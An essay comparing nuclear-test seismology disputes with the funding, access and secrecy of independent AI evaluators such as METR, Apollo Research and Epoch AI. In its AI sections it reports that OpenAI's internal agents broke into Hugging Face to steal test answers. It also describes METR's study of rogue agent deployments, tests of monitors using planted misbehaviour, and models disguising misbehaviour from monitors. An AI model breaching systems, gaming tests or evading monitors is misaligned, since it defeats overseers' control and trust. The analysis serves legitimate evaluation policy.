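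A week after the fax, the *Washington Times* reported that the US government suspected a Russian nuclear test. The newspaper named only one scientist, Alewine, and quoted him as saying that an event "with explosive characteristics" had occurred near the test range. Sykes accused him and others of giving the newspaper outdated and deceptive information. But Alewine's sentence closely matches one that National Security Council staff at the White House had prepared in case the CIA's report leaked. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith 1997) reports that the government released the staff's statement on 27 August, the day before the story appeared. Alewine was probably repeating an agreed line, although he had been sent good reasons to doubt it.

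Sykes thought that whoever leaked the story wanted to discredit the treaty, which President Clinton was about to send to the Senate. The timing fits, but Sykes did not identify the leaker.

### How outsiders identified it

The most useful record came from Kevo, a Finnish station outside the treaty network. ARCESS, a sensitive array nearby in northern Norway, was under repair after a power surge. Kevo had recorded both the tremor and three earlier nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya, so seismologists could compare them on the same instrument and over nearly the same path. The tremor's S-waves were stronger relative to its P-waves than in any of the three explosions, as seismologists would expect from an earthquake. Ringdal saw this in the records, British seismologists got a similar result, and Paul Richards and a colleague at Columbia confirmed it by measuring the ratio at a range of frequencies.

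Kevo also helped locate the tremor. S-waves travel more slowly than P-waves, so the delay between them grows with distance. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, a technical report held by the US Energy Department, used this delay to place the source at least 80 kilometres east of the test site. Data from a second station, on Spitsbergen, put the source beneath the Kara Sea. Both stations belong to the civilian global network, whose records scientists can use without a security clearance.

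The other evidence officials gave the press was weaker than it seemed. They said the tremor's depth was zero, which did not fit an earthquake under the sea, but analysts had set that depth by default because no station was close enough to measure it. Officials also suggested a yield between 100 and 1,000 tons. The data centre had reported a magnitude of 3.9, averaged from two stations, without correcting for how efficiently P-waves travel through the old rock to Scandinavia. Sykes compared the tremor with a nearby earthquake of 1986 and found that the tremor's waves were about a tenth as large, which gave a magnitude of 3.25. An explosion of that magnitude at the test site would have yielded about 50 tons. The Pentagon's experts should have been alert to this error, because a similar one had led to overestimates of the size of Soviet tests in Kazakhstan.

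Funding doesn't explain who got the answer right. The Pentagon had paid for much of NORSAR's equipment, and Alewine's office controlled most American funding for research on verifying the treaty. Ringdal still told Alewine plainly that the tremor was far from the test site. The British seismologists worked for their own defence ministry.

AFTAC, using its secret stations, also reached the right answer. Its classified study of 4 September concluded that the tremor was most likely a small earthquake about 130 kilometres from the test site, as Nilsen (1997) reported for the environmental group Bellona. The public learned of the study only in mid-September, when the Associated Press obtained it. Until then, secrecy had kept the correct finding out of the debate while a mistaken one circulated. On 22 September, when Clinton told the United Nations that he would submit the treaty to the Senate,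 senior officials were still saying that the tremor might have been an explosion.

### The CIA's panel

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked a panel of outside experts to review the intelligence, the seismic data and how the warning had reached policymakers, according to CIA (1997). The agency summarised the panel's conclusions on 4 November. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) quotes the panel's finding that the tremor "was not nuclear" and reports that it almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity at the test site. The panel added that experts could not say with certainty whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

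That left the possibility of a conventional explosion at sea. Sykes objected that such an explosion would have produced a large peak at certain frequencies, and the records had none. The Arms Control Association complained in an editorial, *Testing the CTB Regime*, that the CIA's statement did more to justify the agency's slowness than to explain the tremor. The panel's caution was defensible in a narrow sense, since the treaty bans only nuclear explosions and certainty is a high standard. But even with access to secret intelligence, the panel sounded less sure than seismologists who had used open records.

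The full report became public later, when the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, posted it online.

Russia's atomic energy minister had called the tremor "an ordinary earthquake" on the day the story broke, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997). He was right, but Moscow would have denied a real test too. Norwegian and British seismologists were more useful witnesses because their countries were American allies and had no reason to conceal a Russian test, but Washington was also slow to accept their word.

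Defense Department officials had raised similar alarms before. Sykes counted five small events on or near Novaya Zemlya between 1986 and 1997, most of which officials had called suspicious or impossible to identify. After detailed study, seismologists concluded that all five were earthquakes. One, on 31 December 1992, had a magnitude of only 2.7, yet ARPA hired several consulting firms to examine it, which Sykes said probably cost several million dollars. He also pointed out that Moscow had carried out 40 of its 42 underground tests there between late July and early November, so a tiny test in midwinter would have been odd.

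### What senators heard in 1999

On 30 September 1999 Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, abruptly scheduled a Senate vote on the treaty. Three days later the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. The paper also reported that Russia might have set off two nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya that September. Congressional staff had heard the CIA's new assessment before Lott set the date.

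According to Sykes, General John Gordon, the CIA's deputy director, was the only witness at the hearings who dealt specifically with verification, and he testified in secret. Congress had abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had brought officials and critics together to work through the evidence on Soviet yields, so senators had no similar panel to check the CIA's judgment against open data.

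On 6 October the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America said in a joint statement that decoupling, or muffling a test in a cavity, was credible only for countries with long testing experience, and only up to a few kilotons. Two days later Lott told the Senate that decoupling could make a 70-kiloton test look like a 1-kiloton test. He was relying on Larry Turnbull, the chief scientist of the intelligence agencies' arms control staff, who had said the method was feasible for many countries and could weaken a signal by a factor of up to 70.

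The factor of 70 was measured in the salt-cavity test of 1966, which yielded only 0.38 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment had calculated that muffling 5 kilotons in salt 820 metres down would take a spherical cavity 86 metres across, big enough to hold the Statue of Liberty and its pedestal. Because the volume needed at a given depth grows in proportion to the yield, muffling 70 kilotons would take 14 times the volume, or a sphere more than 200 metres across. No country was known to have muffled a nuclear test in a cavity mined in salt or hard rock. The United States had set off a device in a cavity in soft rock in 1985, but it yielded only 0.02 kilotons. Sykes says that nobody challenged Lott's claim during the debate.

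The alleged Russian explosions of September 1999 were harder to disprove, because they would have been so small. NORSAR continuously calculates the smallest event it would be likely to detect at Novaya Zemlya. On 23 September, one of the two alleged dates, it detected nothing, with a threshold of magnitude 1.84. Any ordinary underground explosion that escaped detection must have yielded less than about one ton, and a fully muffled one probably no more than 15 tons.

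The CIA could still truthfully say that it was unable to rule out a test. Much of the disagreement was about whether such a small test would matter. Sykes argued that Russia could learn nothing from it that it couldn't learn from a permitted subcritical test. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, told senators that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it did not test at all while others could test up to the limit of detection. Better seismology could lower that limit, but never to zero.

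Sykes believed that the mistake of 1997 had contributed to the trouble in 1999. The CIA had neither admitted its haste nor called the tremor an earthquake, and he assumed, without showing who had briefed the senators, that the same people had later misinformed them. The false alarm was one of about a dozen reports of suspected Russian tests that had appeared since 1996, mostly on the front page of the *Washington Times*. A senator who remembered the headlines could easily have thought that Russia kept testing and that nobody could prove it.

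The Senate rejected the treaty that October. Verification may have decided fewer votes than the speeches suggest. Opponents had spent months quietly preparing briefing books, and Sykes concluded that many supposedly undecided senators had already made up their minds. He was a committed supporter of the treaty, so his account of its opponents is not neutral, but others can check his figures for detection and cavity size.

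### A faint signal near Lop Nor

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had used decoupling to hide them. He gave one date, 22 June 2020. According to Rodgers and Bermudez's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, the test-ban organisation replied the same day, saying that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date and that later analysis had not changed this finding.

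Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion about 720 kilometres away, at the Lop Nor test site (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). Yeaw is a former intelligence analyst with a doctorate in nuclear engineering. He said the data did not fit an earthquake or mining blasts, and saw "very little possibility" of anything but a single explosion (Ammon News, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*).

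Once it had an exact time, 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, the CTBTO reported two events, 12 seconds apart, that were too weak for it to establish their cause. It placed them about 60 kilometres apart, which may reflect how hard such weak signals are to locate.

The organisation had another reason to be careful. Sykes explained in 1997 that, during the treaty negotiations, the United States and some other countries had insisted that the organisation's data centre must not say whether an event was an earthquake or an explosion. They reserved that judgment for governments.

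China denied the accusation and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China. The plan to resume testing gave the administration a motive to find a Chinese test, and China had an equally obvious motive to deny one.

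Orda.kz's *Earthquake Recorded in Kazakhstan in 2020 May Have Been China's Nuclear Test* identifies the station as PS23. It is part of the treaty's network, so foreign experts could examine the recording Yeaw relied on. NORSAR, which now gets its core funding for this work from Norway's foreign ministry, found a small signal from the Lop Nor region at the right time. According to the Arms Control Association, NORSAR said the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, which can be a sign of an explosion. But it added that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one station has a good record, and that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation.

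### Why one station is not enough

A single array can estimate where a wave came from. Small differences in arrival time across its seismometers give the direction, and the delay between P-waves and S-waves gives the distance. But at 720 kilometres, a three-degree error in direction shifts the estimated location sideways by nearly 40 kilometres. Stations on other sides of the event would reduce this error, because each gives an independent estimate of its distance from the event.

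A single station records a seismic source from only one direction. An earthquake sends strong P-waves in some directions and strong S-waves in others, so a station located where the P-waves are strong and the S-waves weak will record what looks like an explosion. Readings from other directions would distinguish the two.

Seismologists can also test their methods against known explosions and earthquakes from the same place. They did this in 2022, when a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to the Lop Nor test site. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found that the event's waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests. Its P-waves were roughly 100 times as large as those of a magnitude 2.75 event, which gave them a much stronger signal to compare.

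Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the treaty network's recordings for smaller events in an area of western China about 750 kilometres across. The treaty organisation's normal bulletin misses many events below about magnitude 4 there. Kitov's method slides the waveform of a known event along the new recordings and looks for matches, which can reveal signals ordinary detection misses. In three days of data, he found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June.

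Twenty of the 30 events occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich Mean Time, which suggested to Kitov that most came from mines and other industry. The alleged test also fell within those hours. That makes a mining blast a little more plausible, but a government hiding a test might also choose hours when industrial blasts are common.

Kitov's paper doesn't examine the signal at 9:18 because the news reports he worked from did not give the time of the alleged test. The known events he used all dated from 2003 or later, and China's last announced nuclear test was in 1996, so his search was better suited to finding more earthquakes and mine blasts than a new explosion at the test site. According to the Arms Control Association, two experts at Lawrence Livermore's Center for Global Security Research suggested in 2020 that comparisons with past nuclear tests might reveal new explosions of only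 a few tons. Such a search would test the American claim more fairly.

### Was the explosion muffled?

Ben Dando of NORSAR told Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, that if the signal came from an ordinary underground explosion, the yield was perhaps tens of tons. Setting off the explosion in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling, could have hidden a yield of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. Yeaw said China had used decoupling but would not say how large the explosion was.

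Experts disagree about how easy this would have been. Rodgers and Bermudez call Lop Nor suitable because it lies in a salt lake, but China's known underground tests there were in granite and other rock. The National Academies estimated that a cavity in rock would weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, compared with 70 in salt. Sykes argued in 2000 that western China was too dry to hollow out large salt cavities with water, the easiest way to make them.

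Even the evidence from old tests is in dispute. In 1976, the Soviet Union set off a partly muffled explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity at Azgir, Kazakhstan. Kitov says the cavity hid it from seismologists outside the country, whereas Sykes says many stations recorded it, some of them far away.

Decoupling would explain why a real test produced such a weak signal, but a small earthquake would also produce one, so the weak signal is not evidence that China used a cavity. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nor's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant changes. A test could still have taken place elsewhere on the site or left nothing visible from above.

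On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect muffled explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). It also released radioactive tracers. The Energy Department said it would use the data to check its scientific models and refine its detection methods. If it publishes the recordings, outside seismologists could test their own methods on a muffled explosion of known size. They would still have to allow for the different rock at Lop Nor, and the experiment can't show what happened there in 2020.

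### What held the outside experts back

The American government has released the date, time and approximate magnitude of the alleged Chinese test, and named the station that recorded it. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) says that Yeaw also presented an analysis of the signal, and *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, says that the administration showed a seismic trace. The government has not published its evidence for a cavity, and Yeaw declined to answer when NPR asked whether there was any intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

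Some outsiders give the government the benefit of the doubt. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment, told NPR that he took the claim seriously because secret intelligence might support it and because China had been so active at Lop Nor. Both points are reasonable, but in 1997 American analysts also had secret intelligence about a busy test site, and it helped mislead them. The intelligence on China may be much better, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing it.

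Secrecy therefore limits what NORSAR can say about the accusation as a whole. It doesn't explain why NORSAR could not identify the signal, since NORSAR had the recording. There is also little sign that money influenced NORSAR's answer. Norway strongly supports the test-ban treaty, yet NORSAR volunteered that the signal had features of an explosion. It also declined to endorse the American claim, although American agencies had paid for some of its research until 2021.

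The main obstacle was the weak signal. The 1997 tremor was larger, and seismologists had usable recordings from several stations, one of which had also recorded past nuclear tests. For the smaller event in June 2020, they had only one good recording. Chinese stations closer to Lop Nor may have recorded it more clearly, but the Chinese government would have to release the data. China's arrest of Youlin Chen, who studied North Korean tests with Chinese colleagues, gives foreign seismologists good reason not to travel there to request it.

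## Who pays and gives access to the experts who check AI systems?

NORSAR could examine the signal from Lop Nor without asking China or the United States. People who test AI systems seldom have that freedom. They can test a released model, but they need the company's permission to examine an unreleased one or to see how the company's staff use AI. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for signs that a system might work against the people in charge of it.

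### Money and free computing

METR, an American nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Its money comes mainly from donors, including the UK AI Security Institute and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

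METR does accept "significant free tokens" from developers. Companies charge for their models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and an agent working on a long task can use millions of them. METR uses the free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. With $71 million, it could probably pay for much of this computing itself, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model.

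The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a similar rule about money. It accepts computing credits but no cash from the developers of the most advanced AI systems, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). His *The Launch of AVERI* describes a think tank that is trying to make outside audits of those systems effective and universal.

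Unlike METR, AVERI takes donations from AI company employees. Brundage told The Decoder that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may be true, but such employees often also own shares in their companies. AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* lists the AI Underwriting Company among the other donors. An insurance business may gain if audits become routine, which would give it a commercial interest in AVERI's success, though not in a favourable verdict on any one developer.

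Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users and developers, has raised money from venture investors. As a nonprofit it had received philanthropic money, including $2,178,700 listed in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It is building tools that monitor AI agents and wants its first customers to be companies at the forefront of developing or using agents. It will also keep evaluating the leading developers' models, so the same company could be its customer and have its models tested by Apollo.

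Apollo addresses this conflict by reserving one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. If the board grows to six, it will have two such seats. These directors would still hold only a third of the votes, so they could not outvote the other directors to stop a profitable but unwise contract.

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, the two have tested a model together before its release. Neither needs developers' money to pay its staff, but both need developers to provide unreleased models, and their governments can decide what they publish.

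### What the testers may say

METR's freedom to publish has grown since its first tests. When it examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude, it worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. In the post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to say that it had audited either model. Some later agreements required it to submit reports for the company's approval.

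In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw text these models write while reasoning. They also shared confidential information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies could decide which of their secrets METR disclosed but had no right to approve the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

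However, the terms let a company leave at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. Readers of the report, which covers four companies, can't tell whether a fifth withdrew after METR found something alarming there.

METR also admitted that it needed good relations with the companies and that this had affected its judgment. It did not push back on many redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Readers don't know which claims METR left out, but they know that it held back, whereas historians have had to guess whether Pentagon contractors did the same.

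METR has still published conclusions that a developer would not have wanted. Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In May METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic did not cut METR off, since METR published reviews of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. This is encouraging, but calling an argument inadequate is milder than calling a model dangerous. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

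OpenAI had more influence on METR's account of an incident that summer. OpenAI's internal agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR (2026) disclosed in its August report that, after hearing from OpenAI, it had made redactions, corrections and changes to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Corrections can improve a report, since a company may know facts that an investigator has wrong. Letting the company influence the emphasis is harder to justify, because emphasis affects how serious the incident seems to readers.

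METR's staff also work under secrecy rules similar to those for seismologists with security clearances. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the people testing it can see its output. Staff may use only public information when commenting on a developer. They must also avoid confirming that METR lacks access to something, because people could then work out by elimination what it does have access to. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews, much as the Energy Department trained its staff to deflect such questions. A METR researcher who knows from a private test that a developer's public claim is misleading may have to keep quiet.

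### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that publishes data and research on AI progress. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them.

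The November announcement did not mention OpenAI. The contract barred Epoch from publicly naming OpenAI without its permission, which Epoch had requested but not yet received. OpenAI gave permission in December, just before announcing that its new o3 model had achieved a record score on the problems. Epoch then updated its paper to acknowledge the support, but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

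Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. They had signed nondisclosure agreements to keep their problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI's contract doesn't excuse all of Epoch's silence, because Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

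*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the arrangement, and in January 2025 Epoch gave a fuller account. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote, "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent". He said OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. People replying to the post noted that breaking a written promise would have been legally riskier. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not used the problems at all to guide the development of o3.

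Nobody has shown that McAleese was wrong or that o3's score was inflated. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch "can't vouch for it", The Decoder reported. To check the score, Epoch first had to finish a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

The 50 problems give only partial protection. OpenAI would still get the questions, and it could pay mathematicians to solve them. The set is also so small that a modest amount of improper training could go unnoticed. If a model solved 25 percent of the other 250 problems, and the two sets were equally hard, it would have to score about 12 percent or lower on the 50 before chance became an unlikely explanation for the gap.

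Epoch remained free to test any company's models and publish the results, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch therefore tested competitors' models on problems that OpenAI could study in advance. For later work, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. It also accepted another commission from OpenAI, for harder problems.

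Under its current policy, described in *Our funding*, Epoch AI considers whether a partnership would leave it full editorial independence. It also lists large gifts publicly. According to its *Support us*, the foundation Coefficient Giving gave it $70,000 for FrontierMath in March 2025.

OpenAI's funding could hurt Epoch's credibility without changing any scores. The Pentagon was also the main sponsor of test-ban seismology and had a stake in its results, but anyone could buy the records of the seismic network it paid for. OpenAI kept the test questions private and, at first, did not make its role as funder public.

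### The secret American rules

CAISI's problems have come from its own government. In May 2026, the centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that it would test them in classified environments. The Commerce Department later removed the announcement from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

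On 2 June President Trump signed an order on testing advanced models. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The agencies also had to design a "voluntary" framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was covered. The government could then have access to the model for up to 30 days before its release.

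Officials soon told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In an August letter, Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked why the White House had reportedly removed two of the centre's leaders and blocked its reports. He also complained that CAISI would not publish findings about how Chinese models manipulate content (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). If he is right, a wish to shield American companies can't fully explain why CAISI isn't publishing.

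*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished its AI framework on 1 August but would not reveal its contents or who had seen it. Big companies had read it, but most developers of open-source models had not, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government quickly handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but by November the administration was refusing to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses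 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

It is not clear how voluntary the framework is. In May, Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) argued that the administration had no authority to make developers submit models for testing. But in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result licensing in practice, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached the same view.

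The government has good reason to hide the test itself. The test's tasks might help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass them. But those reasons don't explain why the public can't know which companies take part or what law applies.

This secrecy also goes further than it did in the dispute over Soviet tests. AFTAC hid its measurements, but the 150-kiloton limit was public. In the AI framework, the threshold is classified too. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* pointed out that most staff at AI companies have no clearance, so researchers may not know whether the order covers the model they are training. Outside experts are worse off than Lynn Sykes was in 1984, because they have neither the threshold nor the measurements.

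### Possible remedies and their costs

If developers paid into a common fund and somebody else chose the testers, no company could punish an unwelcome report by cancelling a contract. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* describes a $10 million industry fund in which developers have already pooled money, about a seventh of what METR raised in six months of 2026. The paper argues that the field needs other funders, because developers tend to prefer safety measures that improve their own finances. Companies could shrink a voluntary fund whenever they liked. A compulsory fee would prevent that, but legislators would have to agree on who pays and who counts as a qualified tester.

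Insurers and business customers could pay for audits or demand them, as The Decoder suggested in its report on AVERI. An insurer has reason to want an accurate result because it pays for the losses. But it has little reason to pay for tests of dangers that its policies exclude, which may include the worst disasters.

Public grants would reduce dependence on companies, and governments are willing to pay, as METR's British and European funding shows. But the agency that pays may steer the research or keep it to itself. Epoch promises editorial independence but accepts that some work for governments on sensitive subjects will stay unpublished. Grants from several countries would help, because no single government could then silence a tester by withdrawing its money.

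Legal protection would mostly help people who test released models. A developer can close a researcher's account for breaking its terms of use, or threaten to sue, even if the researcher was only looking for faults. A law could forbid this when the testing is honest and the researcher reports dangerous findings privately first. Attackers would then claim to be researchers, so somebody would have to tell the two apart. The law would not give researchers access to unreleased models. It could also let testers break a nondisclosure agreement to warn a regulator of serious danger, but developers might respond by showing them less.

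Guaranteed access would address that problem. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees and report publicly on what they find. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. During a three-week visit in 2026, one employee each from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

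METR wants companies to log their agents' misbehaviour and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In 2025, METR suggested that the US government prepare rules requiring developers to report training runs above a certain size and submit their safety plans to outside oversight.

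More access would bring more security risks. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to some public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Evaluators with the same access as employees would be much more valuable targets. Disclosure rules may also discourage developers from looking for problems, as METR acknowledges in a proposal summarised in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR suggests sharing the most sensitive information only with governments or trusted intermediaries. That would protect the information but divide AI experts into those who have seen the evidence and those who have not, as security clearances divided seismologists.

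### How far the comparison with seismology holds

Seismologists in Norway could record an explosion in Kazakhstan without Moscow's consent. An AI company gives off no comparable signal when it trains a model or runs agents on its own computers. Occasionally the effects do reach outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but outsiders can't rely on such accidents to monitor a company.

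Data centres are easier to watch because they are large and use a lot of electricity. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $2.74 million for a public tracker of them. If governments agreed to limit the computing power that companies use for AI, outsiders might be able to spot a large undeclared site. But they couldn't tell from the building what its computers were training, just as a seismologist can sometimes locate a tremor but not identify it.

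AI evaluators also have trouble checking their own methods. Seismologists argued about Soviet yields for years, but every estimate was in kilotons, and in 1988 the Joint Verification Experiment gave them a measured explosion to compare with their formulas. In a pilot study, METR examined whether a company's agents could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. Experts might disagree indefinitely about "plausibly", because no single measurement would settle it.

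Narrower questions can have a known answer. A tester can secretly plant 50 examples of bad behaviour in an agent's records and count how many the company's monitor catches. This is the closest AI evaluators can get to setting off an explosion of known yield. It works only if real misbehaviour looks like the planted kind, and a capable model may learn to disguise it. Seismologists had to allow for governments that might muffle a test, but not for rock that behaved differently when monitored. In September 2026 Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that the tools for detecting models that disguise their misbehaviour were getting worse.

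Results about AI systems also go out of date faster than seismic ones. A formula for Nevada remained useful for decades because the rock stayed the same, whereas METR expected its finding about rogue deployments to change substantially within months.

The two fields are otherwise very similar. Both rely on a small group of experts who know one another. In a statement reproduced by Haggstrom in *The situation we are in*, METR complains that independent organisations have too few resources for all the tests that companies and governments request. These organisations also compete with developers for staff, and Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the companies it assesses. A seismologist might have lost a contract by annoying the Pentagon, while an AI tester who annoys a developer might lose both access and a possible future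 employer.

There are also few funders. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has supported Apollo, Epoch and AVERI, and in October 2026 it gave Epoch another $22.7 million. A foundation that sells no AI is a better sponsor for this work than a developer. But if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, several organisations could be short of money at the same time, as seismologists were when ARPA stopped paying for the worldwide network.

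Both fields have secrets worth keeping, but openness is riskier for AI evaluators. Seismologists could use the yield of an old test, once the United States released it, to improve their next estimate, but AI developers can train on published test questions, which may make the next score less meaningful. Evaluators can still publish their methods, their funding and the terms of their access without giving away any questions.

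Money and access also push experts in opposite directions in the two fields. The Pentagon paid American seismologists to watch a rival, so its officials had more to lose from a missed violation than from a false alarm. An AI developer gives testers access to its own product, and it would usually rather they missed a problem than reported one that isn't there. The claims that METR left out of its pilot report were unflattering. A Pentagon statement in the 1980s that Moscow had cheated therefore deserved more suspicion than a statement that it had not, whereas a tester who relies on an AI developer's goodwill deserves more suspicion when reporting no problems.
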